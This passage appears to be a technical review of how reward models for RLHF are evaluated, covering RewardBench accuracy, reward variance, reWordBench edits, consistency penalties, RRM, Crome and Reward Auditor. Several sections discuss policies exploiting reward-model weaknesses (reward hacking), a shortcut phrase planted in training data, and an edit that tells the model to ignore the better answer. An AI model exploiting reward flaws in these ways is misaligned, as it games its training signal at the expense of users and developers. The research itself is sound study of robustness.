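The winner in this comparison was both larger and more accurate. But Wang, Lee and colleagues found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy, and that the top-scoring reward model was not necessarily the best choice. Low scores usually led to poor policies. They suggest that small differences between scores above 90 mean little, and that how easily a policy can exploit the reward model matters more.

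Two changes to training improved results with the weakest reward model. Training with it originally held up for 350 steps. Averaging the loss over each answer before averaging over the batch extended this to 550 steps, and limiting extreme rewards extended it to 950. The ordinary ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 48.7 and then to 50.8. The style-adjusted score rose from 43.1 to 46.6 but then fell to 45.8, so the last gain was probably more in style than substance. Neither change made much difference with the largest reward model.

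### Choosing the test pairs

Accuracy depends on the pairs used to measure it, so some of the poor predictions may come from using the wrong pairs. Wen and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers from the policy being trained, but found no consistent benefit. For PPO, these pairs gave a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original RewardBench pairs. For best-of-n, the correlation was 0.64 with the policy's pairs and 0.75 with the RewardBench pairs.

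The quality of the answers in the test set mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked each prompt's answers by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of top and middling answers best predicted PPO results, while accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers best predicted best-of-n results. They attribute the difference to PPO optimising harder, which puts more of its answers near the top of the ranking. That can't be the whole explanation, because best-of-1,280 sampling also depends on which answers get the very highest scores.

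How well accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the prompts. Under best-of-n, accuracy on coding prompts correlated with coding results at 0.72, and accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with mathematics results at 0.61. Under PPO, the mathematics correlation was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt changes how the policy answers others, which cannot happen in best-of-n sampling. Paraphrasing the test prompts barely affected predictions for best-of-n, but steadily weakened them for PPO as the share of paraphrased prompts grew.

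Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, collecting more answers per prompt usually worked better than adding prompts. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of comparisons that annotators would have to make, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-n and was not significant for PPO.

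A KL penalty appeared to make PPO more predictable. The rank correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. But the main experiment, which also had no penalty, gave 0.61. The gap between the two no-penalty results suggests that some of the apparent effect is noise. Shang and colleagues keep the test pairs but weight each error by its likely harm to training. This usually gives a higher correlation, though it can still be weak.

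### Accuracy on human votes

Accuracy was a better predictor in an experiment where people judged the finished policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and scored the answers with nine popular reward models. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one and trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

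The researchers had also built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 16,038 earlier votes on the same site about answers from 20 other chatbots. Accuracy on those votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' final ratings, higher than any other measure they tried. Reward models that put the 20 chatbots in the right overall order had almost no advantage. Frick, Li and colleagues suggest in a blog post on the benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, that this is because training depends on judging individual answers, while the overall order matters more for comparing finished chatbots.

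Among the same nine reward models, higher accuracy on RewardBench, which uses a different set of pairs, went with lower policy ratings. Frick and colleagues had picked the nine partly because they did well on RewardBench, which limits how well the benchmark can separate them. Still, a developer who chose among them by RewardBench score would have done worse than one who chose by agreement with human votes.

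The choice of reward model affected the resulting policy's rating. The best policy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the untouched Llama model. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the untouched model, though within the margin of error. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy rated 1204, while the 20-billion-parameter version produced one rated 1173.

A reward model's weakest categories were slightly more informative than its average. Frick and colleagues put its accuracy in categories such as hard prompts, easy prompts, coding and mathematics on a common scale, then gave more weight to the lower scores, which raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training, so a good average doesn't make up for it.

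The correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, and its standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.95. DPO is also a mild test of a reward model, because the policy learns from a fixed set of answers and doesn't generate new ones that the reward model might overrate. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

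The votes on both sides of the comparison also came from the same website, so any shared taste for style would raise the correlation. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, but accuracy on questions with checkable answers did not. On the harder prompts, a baseline that simply picks the longer answer matched 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than a 340-billion-parameter reward model did. On checkable questions, the same baseline picked the right answer only 46% of the time.

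### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning, because its scores may be too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread across the answers that a policy actually writes to a prompt:

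$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

The variance of the reward model's scores is half the average squared difference in score between two answers drawn from the policy. It therefore depends on how far apart the scores are, which pairwise accuracy ignores.

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer. Without a KL penalty, training changes that number at the rate

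$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\bigl(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\bigr)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Suppose three equally likely answers score 0, 0.5 and 1. The best answer gets a push of one third of 0.5, or 0.167. If the scores are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 instead, the ranking is the same but the push is only 0.0033. Accuracy is perfect in both cases, yet learning starts 50 times more slowly in the second.

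Multiplying all the scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. It wouldn't help a reward model that gives widely varying scores to answers the policy rarely writes but similar scores to the answers the policy usually writes, because rescaling to a common overall range preserves that pattern.

Razin and colleagues prove that learning can't speed up quickly after a slow start, because the gradient itself changes slowly when the variance is low. The time needed to raise any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

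They also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can improve a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. Such a reward model could give one excellent answer a far higher score than all the others and rank the rest backwards. Nearly every pair would be wrong, but training would quickly make the excellent answer more common. This does not apply to best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

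To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, as the gold model. They trained five proxies on its labels, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy, a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They made a sixth reward model by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt.

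| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

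The squeezed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy reward model raised the gold reward faster than training directly on the gold scores did. After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

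Those correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Among the five ordinary proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more. The results also concern speed. With longer training, the proxies levelled off sooner than the gold scores, and the true reward could start to fall. More accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence, so accuracy still matters for how good a policy can become before it drifts too far.

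How much reward variance matters may depend on the algorithm. Wang, Lee and colleagues used a version of GRPO that divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would cancel out a uniform shrinking of the rewards. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory carry over to GRPO, but the division should help most with the reward model whose rewards were shrunk.

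Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four openly available reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward differed between policies and often wasn't the most accurate one. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in gold reward.

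Low reward variance on Tulu's answers is one possible reason why the Llama-based reward models did so badly in PPO even though they picked the best answers in best-of-n sampling. Low variance would slow PPO without changing which of the 16 answers ranked first. An error that appears only when the policy starts writing new kinds of answers would produce the same pattern.

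## Do more consistent reward models pick better answers in best-of-n sampling?

Any consistency test for best-of-n sampling should be compared with benchmark scores, which already predict results well. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the two. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to be more consistent by giving paraphrases similar scores. This lowered its accuracy on the standard benchmark, but language models acting as judges preferred its picks to those of an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

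### The 28 edits in reWordBench

reWordBench takes labelled pairs from the original RewardBench and edits them in ways that should leave the better answer better. Nine of the 28 edits follow fixed templates, such as adding a space on each side of every punctuation mark. Ten imitate natural variation and noise. In one of these, Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrases the prompt and both answers. The other nine target mathematics, code or safety. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, for example, the right solution always gives its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always gives it under an "# Answer" heading, so one edit swaps the two formats.

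The measure is the drop in ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs the reward model ranks correctly before an edit minus the share afterwards. Wu and colleagues tested seven leading reward models that output a score, three that name the better answer in text, and GPT-4o. The table gives some of their results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the seven that output a score.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
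|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91% | 75% |
| Some letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics pairs | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" after lines of the right program, "# good" after lines of the wrong one | 93% | 22% |

This reward model's score fell from above 95% to 73% when the answer formats were swapped, so it had probably been getting some mathematics pairs right because it favoured boxed answers. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model scored 94% before the same swap and 95% after it.

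Adding "# bad" to both programs did not change accuracy, because any penalty for the word cancelled out, as the list bonus did in the kettle example. When the programs had opposite labels, the comments outweighed the code in most pairs. A policy's candidate answers also differ in format and phrasing, so edits that change the two answers differently should be more informative about best-of-n sampling.

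Eighteen of reWordBench's 28 edits to RewardBench changed which of the seven scoring models was most accurate. Wu and colleagues infer that, if reWordBench measures quality better, RewardBench may not rank reward models by their real quality. But some of the edits have little to do with choosing among a policy's answers. Chatbots rarely write English words with Cyrillic letters, so errors on such text would almost never affect a pick. Some edits even raised accuracy. Appending strings such as "and true is true" to the prompt and answers raised QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 71% to 83%.

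### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

To make a reward model more consistent, Wu and colleagues changed its training loss. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each answer. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ with rating $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss averages

$$(RM(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The first term is the squared gap between the reward model's score and the human rating. It replaces the Bradley-Terry loss because this dataset has ratings instead of preferred and rejected answers. The second term is the squared gap between the scores for the original and the paraphrase, weighted by $\alpha$, which Wu and colleagues mostly set to 10.

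Suppose an answer has a rating of 3, and the reward model scores it at 3.2 and its paraphrase at 2.7. The first term is (3.2 − 3)² = 0.04, and the second is 10 × (3.2 − 2.7)² = 2.5. The next update therefore goes almost entirely toward closing the gap between the two scores. The first term stops the reward model from giving every answer the same score.

Wu and colleagues also trained a control that treats the paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating. Its loss is $(a-s)^2+(b-s)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the scores for the original and the paraphrase. This can be rearranged as

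$$2\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-s\right)^2+\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

The control therefore also has a consistency penalty, with a weight of 0.5 instead of 10, so it tests a weaker version of the same treatment as well as the effect of extra text.

| RewardBench category | Pairs | Standard | Control | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Original | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| | Edited | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
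| Chat Hard | Original | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| | Edited | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | Original | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| | Edited | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | Original | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| | Edited | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in all four categories and raised it on the edited pairs in three. The drop in accuracy from original to edited pairs shrank in every category, but this overstates the improvement because the drop also shrinks when accuracy on the original pairs falls. On Chat Hard, it shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, it shrank even though accuracy on the edited pairs also fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell there because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

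The penalty also helped with edits very unlike paraphrasing. One template puts the better answer in the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. Without the penalty, accuracy under this edit was 28.2%, far below chance. It rose to 65.8% with $\alpha$ at 10 and to 72.0% with $\alpha$ at 20, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 85.5% to 82.6% and 80.2%. Surprisingly, on Chat Hard the drop under paraphrasing itself only fell from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

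### Picks from 64 answers

For the best-of-n test, Wu and colleagues used the 2,985 prompts in RewardBench and 3,000 from UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. They drew 64 answers per prompt from a Llama 3 model trained on example answers. The standard reward model and the one with the penalty each picked the answer it scored highest. Two language models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged which pick was better.

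In a variant called RAFT, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the answers each reward model picked for UltraFeedback prompts. They then sampled one answer from each resulting policy for every RewardBench prompt. This tests whether better picks also make better training examples.

Both judges favoured the reward model with the penalty in all three settings, with a top win rate of 59%. With about 3,000 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is less than two points, so the choice of prompts can't explain a lead that large. The advantage is still modest compared with the gain from optimising at all, since answers obtained with the penalised reward model won between 60% and 80% of comparisons against the unoptimised policy.

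Language model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs of answers that differed in length by at most three tokens (words or pieces of words). They also left out identical answers. The win rates for the reward model with the penalty were:

| Setting | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, RewardBench prompts | 58% | 50% |
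| Best-of-64, UltraFeedback prompts | 57% | 54% |
| RAFT, RewardBench prompts | 52% | 47% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the penalty still helps when length is controlled. That fits the Llama column but not the Qwen column, which has a tie, a small win and a small loss. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is six to ten points. A 58% win rate can be distinguished from an even split only with about 150 or more comparisons. The test therefore can't confirm the advantage or rule it out.

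The Llama judge is also less independent than the Qwen judge, because the same Llama model wrote the paraphrases used in training. The penalised reward model was trained on thousands of these paraphrases and the standard one was not, which may have biased the penalised model towards answers that the Llama judge rates highly. Human judges would settle the matter, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings might give different results.

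### Was consistency the cause?

The two reward models began from the same language model and learned from the same human ratings, so differences in their picks should come from the penalty, the added paraphrases or chance variation between training runs. A correlation across published reward models would leave many more explanations open, because those models differ in size, data and training method.

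However, one pair of reward models can't show how well consistency predicts the quality of a model's picks. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy drops for eleven existing reward models but reported best-of-n results only for the ones they trained, so their experiment doesn't show whether the existing model with the smallest drop would pick the best answers. They also didn't report win rates for different values of $\alpha$. If picks had improved steadily as the penalty grew, there would be stronger evidence that consistency caused the improvement.

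The control would have helped too, but Wu and colleagues used it only on reWordBench. Their best-of-n comparison includes only the standard reward model and the one with the penalty. If the control had picked equally good answers, the improvement would more likely have come from seeing more varied text, or a small amount of consistency would have been enough to produce it.

The drop in accuracy that Wu and colleagues saw on the original pairs is also hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of why the penalty works. In that explanation, each score includes a random error that depends on the wording, and the penalty shrinks this error. Shrinking it should improve both accuracy and the best-of-n picks. In the earlier example with normally distributed quality, halving the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 75% to 85% and the average quality of the best-of-64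 pick from 1.66 to 2.10.

They argue that shortcuts such as the boxed answers partly inflated accuracy on RewardBench, so a reward model that stops relying on them loses points without getting worse at judging. This may explain part of the drop, but the boxes appear only in mathematics pairs, and Reasoning, the category that contains them, lost only 1.7 points, while Safety lost 5.7 and Chat Hard lost 4.2. Either those two categories contain shortcuts that nobody has identified, or the penalty made the model worse at judging them in ways that the judges didn't notice or that mattered little when choosing among 64 answers from one policy.

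It is also unclear how much the penalty reduces bonuses for format. Llama was instructed to keep the style of the text when paraphrasing, so a bulleted list would probably stay a list. The penalty would then not directly reduce a bonus for lists, which is the sort of error that does most harm in best-of-n sampling. The improvement on the "ignore" edit suggests that the penalty affects more than sensitivity to wording, but Wu and colleagues did not measure the format of the selected answers.

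Of the two reward models, the one with the higher RewardBench score picked worse answers, which shows that accuracy on a standard benchmark can favor the wrong model. Accuracy on the edited pairs favored the model that picked better answers in three of the four categories. But this is also pairwise accuracy, measured on less familiar text, so the experiment supports using better test pairs at least as much as it supports measuring consistency separately.

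### RRM and Crome

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, try to remove shortcuts without listing them in advance. They add answers from unrelated prompts to the training data. In the added pairs, an answer written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt, and two unrelated answers count as a tie. A reward model that favours bold text whatever the question will then often be wrong on these pairs.

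Liu and colleagues sampled answers from Gemma-2-9B-it to the prompts in AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Its two scores are a raw win rate and one statistically adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | Answers to choose from (n) | Length-adjusted win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
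| RRM | 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Standard | 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |

RRM's lead over the standard reward model in length-adjusted win rate doubled from 11 points with eight answers to 22 with 64. We would expect this if the standard model's picks depend more on its errors when it has more answers to choose from. The lead in plain win rate was smaller, at three points with eight answers and five with 64. RRM's picks were also about 40% shorter, so much of its adjusted lead depends on how the benchmark corrects for length. Judges usually prefer long answers, so the plain figures are a conservative estimate of the benefit.

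Liu and colleagues also tested whether selection would favour a shortcut planted in the training data. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred answers, then trained a standard reward model and an RRM on that data. Next they added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of the policy's answers and counted how often each reward model picked an answer containing it. At the 5% rate, the phrase appears at least once in 34% of sets of eight answers and 96% of sets of 64, so a reward model that strongly favours it would have many more chances to select it from the larger sets. The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the standard reward model did. Differences in answer quality can't explain this, because they added the phrase at random.

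*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains reward models for both senses of consistency. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The researchers had a Crome-trained model and a standard reward model pick from the same policy's answers to the RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 judged the picks.

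| Answers to choose from (n) | Crome wins | Standard wins | Ties | Crome's share of wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

When there was a winner, Crome won two times in three, whether it chose from four answers or 32 (last column). Its lead over all prompts grew at larger n only because ties became less common. This is probably because two reward models are less likely to pick the same answer from a longer list. The larger lead therefore doesn't support Srivastava and colleagues' interpretation that Crome resists rare shortcuts, which are more likely to turn up among many answers.

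Crome also won about two thirds of decided comparisons against RRM, which Srivastava and colleagues trained themselves. RRM was more robust than the standard reward model in another of their tests, averaging 64.7% on reWordBench's edits compared with 60.0%, but this made no visible difference to Crome's win rate. If robustness translated directly into better picks, Crome should have won less often against RRM than against the standard model. However, the researchers did not compare those two models' picks directly, and win rates against a shared opponent don't always show which of two models picks better answers.

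Both methods also raised accuracy on RewardBench, so their results don't separate consistency from accuracy as Wu and colleagues' experiment does. RRM improved accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%, and the best version of Crome improved it from 81.2% to 87.8%. The same problem affects Crome's results on tests with more objective outcomes. The answers it picked did better than those picked by both models it was compared with on GSM8K's mathematics problems. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, its picks complied with far fewer harmful requests while refusing about as many harmless ones, and this advantage did grow with n. But Crome's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs had risen from 77.5% to 87.1%, so ordinary pairwise accuracy would have predicted safer picks too.

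## Do more consistent reward models train better policies?

The evidence that more consistent reward models train better policies is encouraging but limited. Shen and colleagues trained two policies with reinforcement learning, and raters preferred the one trained with the more consistent reward model by 42% to 31%. A later study of ten reward models found that consistency correlated strongly with how well training holds up under noise, but it did not measure how good the policies were. In another experiment, a more robust reward model made almost no difference to the policy.

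### The two scores in Contrast Instructions

Each item in Contrast Instructions has two similar prompts, $I^A$ and $I^B$, and the answer people preferred for each, $r^A$ and $r^B$. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing and the other asks what ROM stands for. Response consistency is the share of items in which the reward model $R$ scores the right answer above the answer to the other prompt:

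$$R(I^A, r^A) > R(I^A, r^B)$$

Instruction consistency fixes the answer and swaps the prompt. "Random Access Memory" should score higher under the RAM prompt than under the ROM prompt:

$$R(I^A, r^A) > R(I^B, r^A)$$

Random guessing gets 50% on both. Shen and colleagues took their items from four datasets: StackExchange questions, translations, news summaries and paraphrased tweets. They found prompts that were close but not equivalent by using a language model that measures similarity between sentences.

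Shen and colleagues then tested reward models built on LLaMA-7B. Standard ones did little better than guessing, while people got about 82% without looking anything up and 96% with search engines and other tools. The researchers also trained reward models on extra examples in the same format as the test.

| Measure | Standard, all four datasets | Contrast-trained, all four datasets | Standard, StackExchange | Contrast-trained, StackExchange |
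|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 53.6% | 64.2% | 50.1% | 60.9% |
| Instruction consistency | 49.4% | 62.9% | 48.2% | 58.4% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 75.6% | 76.6% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

Both consistency scores rose by ten points or more, while pairwise accuracy rose by one point or less. Shen and colleagues call the consistency gains unfair because the extra training examples matched the test.

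The way standard reward models are trained may explain their low scores. Training compares two answers to the same question, and usually both are on topic. A reward model can therefore do well by learning what a good answer looks like in general, without closely checking whether the answer fits the question.

Low instruction consistency could also come from an offset $c(x)$ that the reward model adds to the score of every answer to prompt $x$. The offset cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so training never corrects it, but when the test compares two prompts, it changes the gap between the scores by $c(I^A) - c(I^B)$.

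In theory, this kind of error does no harm in RLHF, because $c(x)$ also cancels in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. A reward model could fail the instruction test because of these offsets alone and still lead to the same policy as one without them, although large offsets might make training noisier. Response consistency compares answers to a single prompt, so it should matter more for the policy.

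### Two policies trained on StackExchange

For the RLHF experiment, Shen and colleagues followed StackLLaMA, a published recipe for training a model to answer StackExchange questions. They used PPO with a KL penalty to train one policy against the standard reward model and another against the contrast-trained model.

GPT-4 graded the policies on MT-Bench, a set of one-turn and multi-turn tasks. Human raters judged answers to StackExchange questions. For relevance, usefulness and factuality, a "yes" counted as 100%, "partial" or "unsure" as 50%, and "no" as 0%.

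| Measure | Policy with standard reward model | Policy with contrast-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, one turn (out of 10) | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns (out of 10) | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Acceptable answers | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |

The gain in usefulness was statistically significant, while relevance and factuality barely changed. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the policy trained with the contrast-trained reward model 42.2% of the time and the other policy 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Three new raters gave almost the same result, 43.2% to 31.8%.

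The margin of error on these preferences is unclear. Shen and colleagues used 500 questions, but the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of votes out of 500. The second group of raters judged the same two policies, so their agreement doesn't show that another pair of training runs would give the same result.

Still, this is some of the best evidence that consistency matters. On the StackExchange data, the two reward models differed by 10.8 points in response consistency but only 0.6 points in pairwise accuracy, so a developer comparing only accuracy would have had little reason to choose one over the other.

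Contrast training might have helped by discouraging the policy from rambling after it had answered the question. StackExchange pages contain comments and competing answers, and in the published examples both policies sometimes added made-up ones after answering. In several examples, the policy with the standard reward model did so at much greater length. Shen and colleagues also noticed that its answers tended to become less useful as they went on, and raters could accept an answer only if it had no redundant information. A reward model that has learned to give lower scores to text from another question might also penalize these additions. That would explain why usefulness improved and factuality didn't, but it is only a guess, and comparing answers of equal length would help to test it.

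The experiment doesn't isolate consistency as the cause. The contrast-trained reward model trained on extra data, and a fair control would have trained on the same amount in the ordinary format. The standard model's StackExchange scores came from StackLLaMA's published checkpoint, so other details of training may have differed too. Contrast training may also have changed the reward variance, which affects how quickly a policy learns.

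Shen and colleagues also trained a reward model on answers with some words replaced by synonyms, and averaged each of its scores with those of very similar training examples. It scored 57.3% on response consistency and 54.1% on instruction consistency, between the standard and contrast-trained models. If a policy trained with it had also performed between the other two policies, that would have been better evidence that consistency made the difference.

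The result also concerns sensitivity to changes in meaning, so it doesn't show that a reward model should give paraphrases the same score. Shen and colleagues did attack reward models with edits meant to preserve meaning, such as synonyms and altered characters. Accuracy fell as the edits accumulated, and larger reward models generally held up better. But they didn't test whether reward models that resist these attacks train better policies.

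### How Reward Auditor measures consistency

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether edits make a reward model less confident in the preferred answer. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred answer is better. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, confidence is 88%. If an edit cuts that lead to 0.5 points, confidence falls to 62%. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the audit records a drop of 26 percentage points in confidence.

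For pair $i$, let $M_i$ be the confidence before the edit and $M'_i$ the confidence after it. The audit calculates an effect size from the drops across all pairs:

$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean}(M_i - M'_i)}{\text{standard deviation}(M_i - M'_i)}$$

Suppose confidence falls by 10, 5, 20 and 8 points on four pairs and rises by 2 points on a fifth. The average drop is 8.2 points and the standard deviation is 8.0, so the effect size is about 1.0.

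A permutation test then estimates how likely chance is to produce such an average. If the edit had no systematic effect, each drop could just as easily have been a rise of the same size. There are 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the five changes, and only two give an average of at least 8.2, so the p-value is 2/32, or about 6%. With more pairs there are too many combinations to list, so the audit uses a random sample. It also corrects for testing ten edits at once, which would otherwise produce more false alarms.

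Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on several parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark of labelled answer pairs. The following counts come from their published results for the chat part.

| Edit | Part edited | Reward models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Random username added | Prompt | 12 |
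| Random web link added | Prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Answers | 4 |
| Markdown formatting | Answers | 9 |
| Synonyms | Answers | 20 |
| Translation | Answers | 22 |
| Translation, with more detail and Markdown | Answers | 11 |

Synonyms and translation caused the largest drops. Zang and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models rely on surface wording more than meaning. But some of the drop may be justified, because the right and wrong answers in RM-Bench often differ only subtly, and a careless synonym or translation could blur the difference. Only four reward models had no significant drop under any of the ten edits.

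A good audit result doesn't mean a reward model is accurate, since one that gives every answer the same score would get a perfect result. This may affect one of the paper's main findings, that reward models are more robust on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the 26 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was 95.9% accurate on the same benchmark's safety questions, but only 62.1% on mathematics and 53.4% on code. When a reward model is close to guessing on code, its confidence is already low and can't fall much further.

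The effect size can also be misleading. An average drop of 2 points with a standard deviation of 4 gives an effect size of 0.5, while an average drop of 10 points with a standard deviation of 50 gives only 0.2. The audit would rate the smaller but more regular drop as worse. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would change its confidence and therefore its audit result, even though best-of-n sampling would pick the same answers.

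### Ten reward models in noisy training

To test whether the audit predicts training outcomes, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk on the chat audit and five with high risk. With each reward model, they used PPO to train two policies from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model. They trained one policy on clean data. For the other, they added the audit's edits to the training prompts and steered the policy towards writing in the altered styles.

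GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts, with instructions to judge logic, accuracy and depth and to ignore style, formatting, language and length. The outcome for each reward model was how often its noise-trained policy beat its clean-trained one. This win rate had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.881 with the audit's risk score, so noisy training generally hurt policies more when their reward model had a higher risk score.

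A correlation this strong is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even with ten reward models. But choosing models from the two extremes makes the correlation look stronger than it would across a typical selection. If all five low-risk models did better than all five high-risk models but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average −0.76, and it would reach about −0.88 or stronger roughly one time in ten. So the result is much better evidence that very robust and very fragile reward models differ than that the audit can rank similar ones. With 100 prompts, each win rate also has a margin of error of up to ten points.

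A larger problem is that each policy competed only against the clean-trained policy from the same reward model. A reward model would get a win rate of about 50% whether its two policies were equally bad or equally good. The experiment therefore can't show which reward model produced the best policy, with or without noise. It also couldn't detect a policy that had learned to raise its reward with needless formatting, because GPT-5 had instructions to ignore formatting.

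The audit also used the same RM-Bench chat data and the same kinds of edit as the training, so the correlation may be weaker for other data or other kinds of noise. Developers have some reason to run the audit if their training prompts contain typos and stray links, but less reason if their prompts are clean.

Zang and colleagues didn't compare the audit with pairwise accuracy, so accuracy might have predicted the same win rates. Model size might have too, since the four reward models with no significant drops have 13 to 34 billion parameters, while the five with the most significant drops all have 7 or 8 billion.

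### When a more robust reward model makes little difference

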